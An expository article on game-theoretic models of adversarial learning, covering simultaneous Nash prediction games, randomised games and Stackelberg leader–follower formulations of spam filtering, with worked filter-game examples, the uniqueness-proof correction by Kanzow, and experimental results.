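# Stackelberg, Cournot, Bertrand and repeated-game models of adversarial learning

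## Adversarial learning as a game

Adversarial learning is the branch of machine learning that studies predictive models whose inputs come, at least partly, from someone who wants the model to fail. Spam filtering is the standard example. An email provider trains a filter on last month's messages, each labeled as spam or legitimate, and spammers then start writing messages to get past it. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how simple statistical classifiers worked well as early filters until spammers learned to insert innocent words and break up telltale ones with stray punctuation. Filter designers caught up with those tricks, and the spammers found new ones. Credit card thieves similarly keep the size and place of their purchases within a range that won't trigger a bank's alarm.

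Most learning methods assume that the training data and the test data (the data the model receives once it is in use) are independent draws from the same distribution. This assumption lets an email provider infer next month's error rate from last month's mail. Spammers violate it by changing their messages in response to the filter. Learning methods exist for data that drift over time, as all mail does, but Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that these methods leave out changes that depend on the classifier itself. If a filter puts great weight on one word, for example, spammers drop the word because the filter relies on it, and the weight becomes useless. The provider's choice of filter therefore partly determines the mail that the filter will have to classify.

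An attacker can also corrupt the training data, which is called poisoning. Vorobeychik's *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* distinguishes poisoning from attacks on a finished model. Poisoning is harder because it usually requires some access to the training data. Researchers have spent more effort on attackers who disguise their inputs to a finished model, and the game models of adversarial learning mostly concern these attackers too.

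### Players, actions and costs

A game in the mathematical sense consists of players, a set of possible actions for each player, and a cost or payoff for each player that depends on what everyone does. Brückner (2012), in *Prediction Games*, put the filtering problem into this form. One player, the learner, chooses the predictive model. The other, the attacker, changes the data that the model will meet. (Brückner's own name for the attacker is "data generator", since this player stands for all senders of mail, honest ones included.)

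The learner's action is a list of model parameters w, for instance one weight per word. The attacker's action is harder to write down, because nobody knows the distribution of future spam. Brückner's solution is to represent the attack by what it would do to mail that the learner already has. The attacker takes the sample D of past messages xᵢ, with their labels yᵢ, and turns it into an altered sample Ḋ of messages ẋᵢ with the same labels. Each player then wants to make its own cost small:

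learner's cost = Σᵢ cᵢ · ℓ(f(ẋᵢ; w), yᵢ) + ρ · Ω(w)

attacker's cost = Σᵢ c′ᵢ · ℓ′(f(ẋᵢ; w), yᵢ) + ρ′ · Ω′(D, Ḋ)

Here f(ẋᵢ; w) is the filter's score for an altered message, and the loss ℓ measures how bad that score is for the learner, given the true label. The weights cᵢ reflect that some errors matter more than others, since losing a business letter can harm a provider far more than letting an advertisement through. Ω(w) penalises extreme parameter values, because Ḋ only approximates future mail and a filter that fits it too closely will do badly on the mail that actually arrives. The numbers ρ and ρ′ set the strength of the penalties.

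For the attacker, ℓ′ measures the loss from the filter's decision, and Ω′ grows with the distance between the original messages and the altered ones. Without Ω′, the attacker could turn every spam message into a perfect copy of a legitimate one. Real spammers can't do this, because the copy would no longer contain their sales pitch. Dalvi and colleagues built the same limit into their model, in which the attacker disguises a message only if the gain from getting it through exceeds the cost of the disguise.

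The two-player model treats thousands of senders as one player and many email providers as the other. Brückner justifies this by assuming that senders do not compete with one another and that learners do not either. This is a fair simplification for a single provider whose opponents all want their mail delivered, but it leaves out anything that rival providers do to each other.

A model of adversarial learning must specify what the attacker wants. The simplest assumption is that the attacker wants to hurt the learner as much as possible. This makes the game zero-sum, meaning one side's loss is exactly the other's gain, and the learner prepares for the worst case. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, consider this too pessimistic for several applications. For example, a thief with stolen account details wants profit, while an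 email provider wants to catch nearly all spam and block almost no legitimate mail, and these aims are not exact opposites. Such conflicts can be modelled as general-sum games, in which gains and losses need not cancel.

Undue pessimism about the attacker can make a classifier less accurate. In *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi report on their earlier work with support vector machines, a standard type of classifier. Models prepared for an attacker who could move a malicious input anywhere within the valid range of the data lost accuracy when the actual attacks were mild. Models prepared for a restrained attacker, who must keep the input useful for its malicious purpose, performed well against both mild and severe attacks. The comparison changes the attacker's powers but not its goal, so it supports general-sum models only indirectly.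 Still, the attacker is restrained because it wants its input to work, and a zero-sum model ignores that interest. Vorobeychik is less worried about assuming the worst case. He grants that maximal error is only a proxy for attackers' goals, but replies that the proxy has served the field well.

Each player's outcome depends on the other's action, so there is usually no action that is best whatever the other does. A player's best response is the action that is best for them given what the other has chosen. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing only their own action. The definition does not cover how players would reach an equilibrium. It also applies when players randomise. For example, a spammer who picks each day's template at random, with fixed probabilities, plays a mixed strategy. Whether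 a prediction game has an equilibrium, and whether it has only one, depends on the losses and penalties.

### What a player knows when choosing

The cost functions leave out who sees what before acting. Game theorists record this in a game tree, or extensive form. Each branching point is a moment at which one player chooses, each branch is an action, and each end point carries a payoff for every player. Take a provider who installs either a strict or a lenient filter, and a spammer who sees which it is and then sends either a trickle of mail or a flood. The tree has four end points, with payoffs (higher is better) that might look like this:

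| Filter | Spam | Provider's payoff | Spammer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| strict | trickle | 3 | 1 |
| strict | flood | 0 | −1 |
| lenient | trickle | 2 | 2 |
| lenient | flood | 1 | 3 |

Backward induction solves such a tree by starting from the last move. The spammer prefers a trickle if the filter is strict, because a flood costs money and hardly any of it gets through, but prefers a flood if the filter is lenient. A provider who works this out expects a payoff of 3 from the strict filter and 1 from the lenient one, so it installs the strict one.

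Nash equilibrium alone permits a second outcome. Suppose the spammer plans to flood whichever filter the provider chooses. The provider then does better with the lenient filter (1 instead of 0), and flooding is the spammer's best response to a lenient filter, so neither gains by changing plans alone. But this equilibrium depends on the spammer's threat to flood a strict filter, and the spammer would lose by carrying it out. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a requirement that excludes such threats. A subgame starts at a single point in the tree where the player to move knows exactly what has happened, and it contains everything that follows. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' plans form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches.

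If the spammer cannot see which filter was chosen, its two choice points belong to one information set, a collection of points that a player cannot tell apart. Formally, the same player must move at every point in the set and have the same actions available at each (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games*). The spammer must therefore pick one action for both points and can no longer plan to "trickle if strict, flood if lenient". No subgame now begins with the spammer's move, so subgame perfection does not rule out any equilibrium. Strict filter with trickle and lenient filter with flood are now both equilibria, each sustained by what the players expect of one another.

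This second version is what game theorists call a simultaneous-move game, even if the provider installs the filter on Monday and the spammer writes on Thursday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two firms planning marketing campaigns. One may settle its plan months before the other, but the game is simultaneous if neither knows the other's plan when it decides. Brückner and colleagues use the word in this sense when they describe players who act without prior information about the opponent's move. Whether a simultaneous model fits a real filter therefore depends on what spammers can find out before they send. They can often find out a good deal; Zhou and colleagues mention, for instance, that a spammer can mail test messages to a filter and watch how it labels them.

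People often confuse sequential games, repeated games and games with hidden payoffs. In a single play of a sequential game, a player sees something of another's move before choosing. In a repeated game, the same players play the same game many times and care about their total payoff, so they may accept a loss now for a gain later. The game they repeat can be simultaneous or sequential. Monthly retraining does not by itself create a repeated game. Brückner argues that spammers rent networks of hijacked computers and want a profit from each campaign, so he treats the months as a series of separate games.

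A provider may see every message a spammer sends and still not know how much a delivered message earns. Li and colleagues distinguish imperfect information, where a player cannot see some of the moves, from incomplete information, where a player does not know part of the game's setup, such as the payoffs. The simultaneous prediction game has complete but imperfect information, because each side knows the other's cost function but does not see the other's choice. Dalvi and colleagues also assume that both sides know all the costs. They admit that this is unlikely in practice, but expect that each side can make at least a rough guess. To make such a guess explicit, modelers usually use a Bayesian game, in which chance first draws the opponent's type (a low-budget spammer, say, or a well-funded one) and the player knows only the odds of each type.

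### Where the models come from

These distinctions first arose in economics, in the study of markets with few sellers. In 1838 Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed rival producers who each decide how much to sell. Joseph Bertrand objected in 1883 that firms set prices, and the model in which they do so is named after him. Both models are simultaneous-move games, because the rivals choose without seeing each other's choices. In Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 model, one firm, the leader, chooses first, and the other, the follower, sees that choice and responds. Li and colleagues trace present-day leader–follower games, including those that schedule coast guard patrols and airport checkpoints, back to this model.

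In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues described classification as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own costs. They proved that an equilibrium exists in a special case, where each disguise costs the adversary either one unit or an infinite amount. They thought computing an equilibrium was infeasible in general, because the number of actions grows doubly exponentially with the number of features. Instead, they started with an ordinary classifier, worked out the lowest-cost disguise that beats it, and then worked out the best classifier against that disguise.

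### The filter game

Two numbers are enough for a prediction game that one can solve by hand. The learner picks a strictness d between 0 and 1, the share of spam that the filter stops. The attacker picks a volume a between 0 and 1, as a share of the most that the attacker could send. The amount of spam that arrives is a(1 − d), and the two sides care about it as follows:

learner's cost = a(1 − d) + k·d²/2

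attacker's profit = a(1 − d) − a²/2

The learner's second term represents honest mail that the filter wrongly blocks. It grows with the square of the filter's strictness d, so a little strictness adds almost no penalty and full strictness adds a large one. With k = 1, the term is 0.005 at d = 0.1 and 0.5 at d = 1. The weight k sets how much wrongly blocked mail matters to the learner, and is 1 unless stated otherwise. The attacker's second term is the cost of sending, which also rises faster than the volume. Here d takes the place of the parameters w in Brückner's scheme, and a takes the place of the altered sample Ḋ. The main simplification is that the attacker chooses how much to send but not the wording.

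If both sides cared only about a(1 − d), the game would be zero-sum, and the provider would block all email as soon as any spam appeared. The second term in each payoff makes the game general-sum, because blocking a legitimate email hurts the provider without benefiting the spammer, and the spammer's sending costs don't benefit the provider.

To find the learner's best response, hold a fixed and differentiate the cost with respect to d. The result is −a + k·d: a small increase in strictness saves a in delivered spam and adds k·d in blocked mail. The two effects balance at

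d = a/k,

and since the second derivative, k, is positive, this is a minimum. (If a is larger than k, the formula goes above 1 and the learner stops at d = 1. With k = 1 this never happens.) Against a volume of 0.6, the learner's best strictness is 0.6, at a cost of 0.42. Both d = 0.3 and d = 0.9 would cost 0.465. A learner who minds blocked mail twice as much, with k = 2, would choose 0.3.

For the attacker, hold d fixed and differentiate the profit with respect to a. This gives (1 − d) − a, which is zero at

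a = 1 − d.

The second derivative is −1, so this is a maximum, and the best volume always lies between 0 and 1. Against a filter of strictness 0.25, the attacker's best volume is 0.75, which earns about 0.28, compared with 0.25 at full volume.

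## The simultaneous-move prediction game

In the filter game, the learner's best strictness is d = a/k and the attacker's best volume is a = 1 − d. A Nash equilibrium must satisfy both equations at once. With k = 1, substituting one into the other gives d = 1 − d, so

d = a = 1/2.

The attacker sends half the maximum volume and the filter stops half of that, so a quarter of the maximum gets through. The learner's cost is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, and the attacker's profit is 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. Neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Moving the strictness to 0.4 or 0.6 while the volume stays at 1/2 raises the learner's cost from 0.375 to 0.38. Moving the volume to 0.4 or 0.6 while the strictness stays at 1/2 lowers the attacker's profit from 0.125 to 0.12. With k = 2, the equilibrium is a strictness of 1/3 and a volume of 2/3.

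Each player can find this point without seeing the other's choice by solving both equations, if it knows both cost functions and expects the other player to solve them too. Brückner and colleagues applied this reasoning to real spam filters, where the learner chooses hundreds of numbers and the attacker can rewrite every message.

### Costs and penalties for a real filter

The cost functions for a real filter are the general ones from the previous section, with losses summed over the altered sample Ḋ. Brückner and colleagues give the two penalties these forms:

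Ω(w) = ½‖w‖²

Ω′(D, Ḋ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ½‖ẋᵢ − xᵢ‖²

Here n is the number of messages and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector.

The parameter ρ′ determines how heavily the attacker is penalized for changing its messages. If ρ′ is very high, the attacker leaves the sample unchanged, and the learner's problem reduces to ordinary training. If it is low, the attacker can change its messages a great deal, and the old ones become a poor guide to the new ones. The learner then needs a large ρ, which keeps the filter from relying heavily on patterns that may soon disappear.

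The weights cᵢ and c′ᵢ can differ for the same message, so the game can be general-sum even if the two loss functions are nearly opposite.

### When it makes sense to play an equilibrium

Brückner and colleagues argue that a rational player should choose its equilibrium action only under four assumptions:

1. Both players choose simultaneously.
2. Both know both cost functions and both sets of possible actions.
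3. Both act rationally, so each tries to make its own cost as low as possible.
4. The game has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

Whether the players choose simultaneously, know the costs and act rationally depends on the application. Email providers and credit card companies do not publish full descriptions of their defences, which supports modelling the choices as simultaneous. If an attacker can study the finished filter before writing any mail, a Stackelberg model is appropriate instead.

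Uniqueness, by contrast, depends on the mathematics of the cost functions. It matters because players who cannot communicate have no way to agree on one of several equilibria. For example, the earlier game of strict and lenient filters has two equilibria when the spammer cannot see the filter. Suppose the provider expects a trickle and installs the strict filter, while the spammer expects the lenient filter and sends a flood. Their moves belong to different equilibria, so the provider gets 0 and the spammer gets −1, each player's worst payoff in the table.

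The opposite mismatch, a lenient filter with a trickle, would give both players 2, so a mismatch is not always harmful. But Brückner and colleagues point out that in a general prediction game, combining actions from two different equilibria can cause arbitrarily large losses for both players. Even players who coordinate may settle on a bad equilibrium. Brückner gives an example with three equilibria, one of which is worse for both players than another.

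### Existence

At least one equilibrium exists if three conditions hold. Both losses must be convex and twice differentiable. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Both penalties must be strongly convex, which means they curve upward everywhere by at least some fixed amount. The action sets must be convex and compact, which means they contain every point between any two of their members, include their boundaries, and do not extend to infinity.

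These requirements ensure that each player has exactly one best response to anything the other does, and that this response changes without jumps as the other's action changes. Brückner illustrates the result with the case where each player chooses a single number. The first player's action runs along the bottom of a square and the second player's runs up the side. The second player's best responses form an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge, and the first player's form an unbroken curve from the bottom to the top. The curves must cross, and every crossing is an equilibrium. A general existence theorem for games with convex costs covers the case where players choose several numbers.

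The requirements are mild by machine-learning standards, but they rule out some natural choices. The simplest loss, which counts 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, is neither convex nor smooth. The presence or absence of words doesn't form a convex set either, so Brückner and colleagues let the attacker choose intermediate values. They expect this to make the filter somewhat more defensive than is ideal, but less so than a filter built for the worst case.

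### Uniqueness, and the flaw in the first proof

Best-response curves may cross more than once, so proving that the equilibrium is unique requires a stronger argument. The pseudo-gradient g is the vector formed by stacking the gradients of each player's cost function with respect to that player's own action. Its matrix of derivatives, the pseudo-Jacobian J, describes how each player's incentive to change its action depends on both players' actions.

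In the filter game, the learner's entry in g is −a + k·d. The attacker's cost is minus its profit, which gives the entry −(1 − d) + a. The pseudo-Jacobian therefore has the rows (k, −1) and (1, 1). A matrix J is positive definite if zᵀJz is above zero for every vector z other than zero. Here

zᵀJz = k·z₁² − z₁z₂ + z₁z₂ + z₂² = k·z₁² + z₂²,

which is always positive. The mixed terms cancel because more spam makes the learner want a stricter filter, while a stricter filter makes the attacker want to send less.

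In 1965, J. Ben Rosen published a theorem showing that a game with this property has at most one equilibrium. If J is positive definite everywhere, then (g(v) − g(u))·(v − u) is positive for any two different points u and v. Suppose u and v are both equilibria. No player can lower its cost by moving away from u, so g(u)·(v − u) is at least zero. By the same reasoning, g(v)·(u − v) is at least zero. Adding the two inequalities shows that (g(v) − g(u))·(v − u) is at most zero, which is a contradiction.

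Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, had already claimed to identify conditions for a unique equilibrium, but Christian Kanzow, a mathematician at the University of Würzburg, found a flaw in their proof. Brückner and Scheffer wrote the pseudo-Jacobian as a sum of two matrices and showed that the eigenvalues of each (the factors by which a matrix stretches certain directions) all have positive real parts. They wrongly inferred that the eigenvalues of the sum must too. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 4) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (4, 1) both have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has rows (2, 4) and (4, 2) and eigenvalues 6 and −2.

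The argument's second gap was that a pseudo-Jacobian is usually not symmetric, and positive eigenvalues do not guarantee that an asymmetric matrix is positive definite. The matrix J with rows (1, 4) and (0, 1) is again a counterexample, since both its eigenvalues are 1 but z = (1, −1) gives zᵀJz = −2.

Kanzow then joined Brückner and Scheffer to write the 2012 paper, which contains a new proof. They split the pseudo-Jacobian into three matrices and worked with definiteness directly. This avoids the error, because adding a positive definite matrix to matrices for which zᵀJz is never negative gives a positive definite matrix. Their main result, Theorem 8, guarantees a unique equilibrium if the existence requirements hold along with three further conditions, one for each matrix.

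One matrix contains the curvature of the losses. It does not prevent a unique equilibrium if the learner's loss and the attacker's loss have the same second derivative at every score. Brückner and colleagues call this condition a crucial restriction, because the game may have more than one equilibrium if the two cost functions differ arbitrarily.

Another matrix sets the penalties against the slopes of the losses. It is positive definite if

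ρ · ρ′ > τ² · Σᵢ cᵢc′ᵢ / (λ · λ′).

The numbers λ and λ′ are the smallest curvatures of the two penalties. The number τ is half the absolute value of the sum of the two losses' slopes at a given score, maximised over all possible messages. If one loss rises exactly as fast as the other falls, the slopes cancel, as the mixed terms did in the filter game. The more the slopes reinforce each other, the stronger the penalties must be. Only the product ρ · ρ′ matters, so a learner facing an attacker who can easily disguise messages can restore uniqueness by penalising its own weights more heavily.

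The last matrix contains the remaining curvature of the penalties. For this matrix, it is enough that both players give each message the same weight, or that the penalty for altering one message does not depend on how the attacker alters the others. The squared-distance penalty always satisfies the second condition.

### Two Nash classifiers

Brückner and colleagues built two classifiers that meet these conditions. Both give each message a score z = wᵀẋ and treat it as spam if the score is positive, with labels y = +1 for spam and y = −1 for legitimate mail. Nash logistic regression uses the logistic loss of ordinary logistic regression:

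learner's loss = log(1 + e^(−yz))

attacker's loss = log(1 + e^z)

The attacker's loss increases with the score regardless of the label, because the attacker also represents honest senders, who lose too when a filter blocks their mail. The learner's and attacker's losses have the same second derivative. When all messages have equal weight, the condition on the penalties simplifies to ρ · ρ′ ≥ 1, which anyone can check before training.

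The Nash support vector machine needed a new loss. A standard support vector machine uses the hinge loss, which is zero for messages that the model classifies correctly with some margin. That makes the solution depend on only some of the training messages, but the hinge loss has a kink and so fails the smoothness requirement. Brückner and colleagues replaced it with a trigonometric loss. It equals −yz when yz is below −s, and zero when yz is above s. In between it is

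(s − yz)/2 − (s/π) · cos(π·yz / 2s),

which joins the two straight pieces smoothly. The number s sets the width of the bend. This classifier has a unique equilibrium under nearly the same condition, ρ · ρ′ > 1 for equal weights.

### Computing the equilibrium

Repeatedly moving both players to their best responses does not always find an equilibrium, even in the filter game. If they start with no filter and full volume (d = 0, a = 1) and respond simultaneously, the pair (d, a) moves to (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) and back to (0, 1), and the cycle repeats forever. If both move only halfway towards their best responses each time, the pair moves to (0.5, 1), (0.75, 0.75), (0.75, 0.5), (0.625, 0.375) and so on, spiralling in towards (0.5, 0.5).

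The inexact linesearch method of Brückner and colleagues takes partial steps of this kind. It chooses their length using a weighted sum, with fixed weights, of how much each player could reduce its loss by switching to its best response while the others stay put. This sum is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. In each round, the algorithm computes the best responses, moves part of the way towards them, and shortens the step until the sum falls by enough. It usually needs only a few rounds, but each requires solving several optimisation problems.

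The other method, extragradient descent, avoids these inner problems. It takes a trial step in the direction that lowers each player's own objective, recomputes the gradients at the trial point, and uses them to update the original point. In effect, each player anticipates the other's next move. Each round takes little computation, but the method often needs several thousand rounds. Neither method was clearly faster in the experiments. Training with the linesearch method took up to 150 times as long as training the corresponding ordinary classifier.

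The experiments also tested how strict the uniqueness condition is in practice. Brückner and colleagues drew 400 emails at a time and ran the algorithms from different random starting points. Whenever the penalties satisfied the condition, all runs reached the same equilibrium. They still did so when the product ρ · ρ′ was too small by a factor of up to four, so the condition is somewhat stricter than necessary on this data. At factors of 8 and 16, some runs failed to converge or headed toward different equilibria.

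### Tests on spam

Brückner and colleagues used four collections of email, each sorted by date: 169,612 messages from an email provider (2007 to 2010), 128,117 from public mailing lists with spam added from the same years (1999 to 2006), 108,178 from their own mailboxes (2005 to 2010), and 75,496 from the TREC 2007 benchmark (about three months). They trained on old mail and tested on newer mail. In the experiment that set the penalties, for example, they trained on the oldest 2,000 messages, tuned on the next 2,000, and tested on the rest. A random split would have put later spam tactics in the training data and hidden the problem the game is meant to address.

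The experiments compared the Nash classifiers with logistic regression, a standard support vector machine, a support vector machine with the trigonometric loss, and Invar-SVM, which is trained against a worst-case attacker who can delete up to 25 words from each spam message. The score was the F-measure, which is 1 for a perfect filter. It combines the share of flagged messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter flags.

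One experiment used a simulated attacker. The learner trained on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages, and the attacker calculated its equilibrium changes from a separate sample of the same size. These are the average scores over 100 repetitions:

| Collection | Ordinary, no attack | Nash, no attack | Ordinary, attack | Nash, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
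| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

"Ordinary" means logistic regression and "Nash" means Nash logistic regression. The Nash filter did better under attack in all four collections, but this protection came with worse results when there was no attack. On the provider's mail, it gained 0.013 under attack and lost 0.033 without one. On the mailing lists, it gained 0.018 and lost only 0.003. The results under attack are the least surprising, because the simulated attacker behaved exactly as the model assumes.

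Real future mail is a better test. Brückner and colleagues split the test portion of each collection into 20 consecutive periods and scored 20 versions of each classifier, trained on different samples of old mail, on every period. With four collections, this gives 80 comparisons between any two methods. Nash logistic regression did significantly better than logistic regression in 59 of them and significantly worse in 5. The Nash support vector machine beat the standard one in 65 and lost in 2. Both Nash classifiers beat Invar-SVM in 57 comparisons, while Nash logistic regression lost to it in 5 and the Nash support vector machine in 3. This supports the view that preparing for the worst case is too pessimistic for spam. The Nash classifiers' advantage was clearest on the provider's mail. On TREC 2007 the methods performed about equally well, probably because mail changes little in three months.

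The Nash filters held up better over time than the alternatives, but Brückner and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove spammers were playing an equilibrium. The filters' advantage also shrank as the training set grew towards 3,200 messages.

The experiments also exposed a difficulty with assuming that costs are known. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate the penalty strengths from the most recent training mail. This worked for the learner's ρ, but the attacker's ρ′ was harder to estimate because it had almost no effect on the scores for that mail, even though it mattered for the later test mail. They instead fixed ρ′ at 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash support vector machine.

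The model allows the attacker to rewrite legitimate mail as well as spam, although few honest senders write with filters in mind. Reassuringly, the equilibrium attack computed for Nash logistic regression on the provider's mail added or deleted at most one word in the average legitimate message, while it added about 23 words to the average spam message and deleted 31.

### Players who randomise

Some games have no equilibrium in which each player makes a fixed choice. Suppose a provider has time to check either the text or the links of each message, and a spammer can disguise only one of them. If the provider always checks the text, the spammer disguises the text. The provider should then check the links, so the spammer should disguise the links, and so on. But if both use a mixed strategy, meaning they choose at random, and give each option equal odds, neither can gain by changing its odds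 alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) studies a simultaneous game of this type. A defender faces someone who is an attacker with probability p and an ordinary user otherwise. The attacker picks one of finitely many attacks, earns a reward that depends on the attack, and loses a fixed amount if the defender detects it. The defender may use any rule that classifies behaviour as "attack" or "normal", and loses from false alarms. The defender tends to want to change any fixed rule. The attacker picks the most rewarding behaviour that the rule lets through, so the defender wants to flag that behaviour too. But flagging behaviour that no attacker uses only produces false alarms, so the defender then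 wants to relax the rule again.

Dritsoula and colleagues found that the defender must randomise, but needs only simple rules that flag everything whose reward to an attacker exceeds some threshold. The defender picks the threshold at random. The attacker imitates the distribution of normal behaviour, but only among the most rewarding options. The unique equilibrium in Brückner's games involves no randomness because those games restrict the learner to one family of classifiers with smoothly adjustable weights and convex costs. That structure disappears when the defender can use any possible rule.

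*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) adds randomness to the prediction game. Each player chooses the parameters of a probability distribution and draws its action from that distribution. In the main version the distributions are normal, so the learner picks an average and a spread for each filter weight, and the attacker does the same for each feature of each message. The aim is to hide the exact filter from the attacker, who then has to change more of each message to have the same chance of getting through.

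Randomizing does not guarantee an equilibrium in every prediction game. Nash's theorem lets players use any probabilities over a finite list of actions, but here they must choose from a limited family of distributions over infinitely many actions. Rota Bulò and colleagues therefore require expected costs to vary continuously with both players' parameters and, roughly speaking, to form a single valley in each player's own parameters. Their support vector machine meets these conditions. Averaging over a normal distribution also smooths out the kink in the hinge loss, so the learner can keep the standard loss.

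Rota Bulò and colleagues also disagree about the importance of uniqueness. Guaranteeing a unique equilibrium usually requires stronger penalties, which weaken both players. A weakened attacker changes its messages less, so the learner needs only a loose boundary around legitimate mail. For this reason, Rota Bulò and colleagues kept a version of the game that may have more than one equilibrium. Their argument is about which filter works best, so two rational players could still aim for different equilibria, though this matters less if real attackers don't calculate equilibria.

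Rota Bulò and colleagues also tested attackers who depart from the model. They measured how many attacks each classifier caught while wrongly flagging only 1% of legitimate items, and gradually increased the number of changes the attacker could make. On TREC 2007 spam, the randomised classifier and Invar-SVM held up better than a standard support vector machine, but the Nash support vector machine did not. The pattern was the same with 5,993 malicious and 5,951 harmless PDF files, though there the randomised classifier and Invar-SVM caught slightly fewer attacks when the attacker changed nothing. The researchers attribute the spam result to more evenly spread weights, which force an attacker to alter more words. They leave open how much of it is due to the randomness itself.

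The Nash support vector machine's poor results on spam don't necessarily conflict with its success on future mail in 2012, because the two tests used different opponents. Brückner and colleagues used the messages that spammers actually sent later. Rota Bulò and colleagues simulated an attacker with perfect knowledge of the finished classifier, which the simultaneous-move game assumes the attacker does not have.

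## The learner moves first: the Stackelberg prediction game

A spammer can learn about a filter by sending it test messages before writing the next campaign. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models the extreme case, in which the attacker knows the filter completely. The learner moves first by publishing the filter's parameters w, and the attacker reads them before transforming the data. The learner anticipates this and picks the w that minimizes its own cost after the attacker responds. Both players' cost functions are the same as in the simultaneous game.

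Brückner and Scheffer gave three reasons why a learner may be unwise to play a Nash equilibrium. If the attacker doesn't play its part of the equilibrium, both sides can end up arbitrarily badly off. The game may also have several equilibria, and the attacker may have probed the filter. They suspect that real spammers often rely on past experience and trial messages, which seems different from calculating an equilibrium.

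The attacker has less to work out in the Stackelberg model, because it only has to respond to a filter it can see. Multiple equilibria aren't a problem either, because, as Brückner points out, the leader's cost is the same in all of them. But the attacker must still minimise a cost function, and the learner must know which one. If the learner misjudges what spammers want, it will prepare for the wrong response. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), the attacker needs full information about the model, and the defender needs perfect information about the attacker's costs and possible actions.

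### The filter game with the learner leading

In the filter game, the attacker's best response to strictness d is still a = 1 − d, but the learner can now count on it. With k = 1, substituting it into the learner's cost gives

(1 − d)² + d²/2.

The derivative, −2(1 − d) + d, is zero at d = 2/3, and the attacker then sends a = 1/3. The learner's cost is 1/9 + 2/9 = 1/3, down from 3/8 in the simultaneous game, and the attacker's profit is 1/9 − 1/18 = 1/18, down from 1/8. With k = 2, moving first would raise the learner's strictness from 1/3 to 1/2 and lower its cost from 5/9 to 1/2.

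The leader's point is not a Nash equilibrium. If the volume were fixed at 1/3, the learner could lower its cost to 5/18, or about 0.28, by reducing strictness to 1/3. The filter is stricter than this volume of spam warrants, but the volume is low only because the filter is strict. If the learner visibly relaxed it to 1/3, the attacker would send 2/3 and the learner's cost would rise to 1/2.

To see this on a graph, put d on the horizontal axis and a on the vertical axis. The attacker's best responses form the falling line a = 1 − d, the learner's form the rising line a = d, and the Nash equilibrium is where they cross. A learner who leads can reach any point on the attacker's line, but no point off it. These are some of its options:

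| Strictness d | Volume a | Learner's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.340 |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.333 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.360 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.500 |

Contours added to this picture join points of equal cost to the learner. At the Nash equilibrium the contour is horizontal, because a tiny change in d alone makes no difference to the cost there. The attacker's line crosses that contour, so the learner can move along the line to a lower cost. At (2/3, 1/3) the contour has a slope of −1, the same as the line. The two touch there without crossing, and every other point on the line has a higher cost. Brückner draws the same picture for a game with curved responses, where the follower's response curve is again tangent to one of the leader's contours at the leader's point.

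### Two nested problems

For a real filter, the learner usually has no simple formula for the attacker's response. It has to solve

minimise over w: the largest value of learner's cost(w, Ḋ) for any Ḋ in R(w),

where R(w) is the set of altered samples Ḋ that minimise attacker's cost(w, Ḋ).

This is a bilevel optimisation problem, meaning that one optimisation problem contains another as a constraint. Taking the largest value matters only if the attacker has several equally good responses. The formula resembles worst-case training, except that the attacker picks only from its own best responses rather than from everything it could do.

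Robert Jeroslow showed in 1985 that bilevel problems are NP-hard even when every cost and constraint is linear, which means that no known algorithm solves all cases in a time that grows only moderately with their size. Part of the difficulty is that the learner must recompute the attacker's response for every w it considers. Limits on what the attacker can do can also put kinks in its response. Suppose the attacker in the filter game must send at least 0.4 to satisfy a client. Its response then falls along 1 − d until d = 0.6 and stays at 0.4 from there on. The learner's cost has a slope of −0.2 just before d = 0.6 and 0.2 just after it. The best strictness is at the kink, where the derivative doesn't exist, so a method that looks for a zero derivative will miss it.

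General-purpose methods replace the inner problem with the conditions its solution must satisfy. Brückner and Scheffer rejected these methods because they work only for small problems and may not even reach a local optimum.

### Turning two problems into one

Brückner and Scheffer's Theorem 1 avoids the kinks by assuming that the attacker can move a message to any point in the feature space and is penalized only based on the squared distance. It also assumes that the attacker's loss ℓ′ is convex and has a continuous derivative. The first assumption doesn't hold when the features record only whether each word is present. Brückner and Scheffer therefore use continuous features computed with principal component analysis and treat every combination of values as a possible message. Brückner calls the result a relaxed version of the original problem.

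Let xᵢ be the feature vector of message i and wᵀxᵢ its score. The attacker's cost for this message is

c′ᵢ · ℓ′(wᵀẋᵢ, yᵢ) + (ρ′/2n) · ‖ẋᵢ − xᵢ‖².

No other message appears in this expression, so the attacker can treat each message separately. Write h(z, y) for the slope of ℓ′ at score z. At the attacker's best choice the gradient is zero:

c′ᵢ · h(wᵀẋᵢ, yᵢ) · w + (ρ′/n) · (ẋᵢ − xᵢ) = 0.

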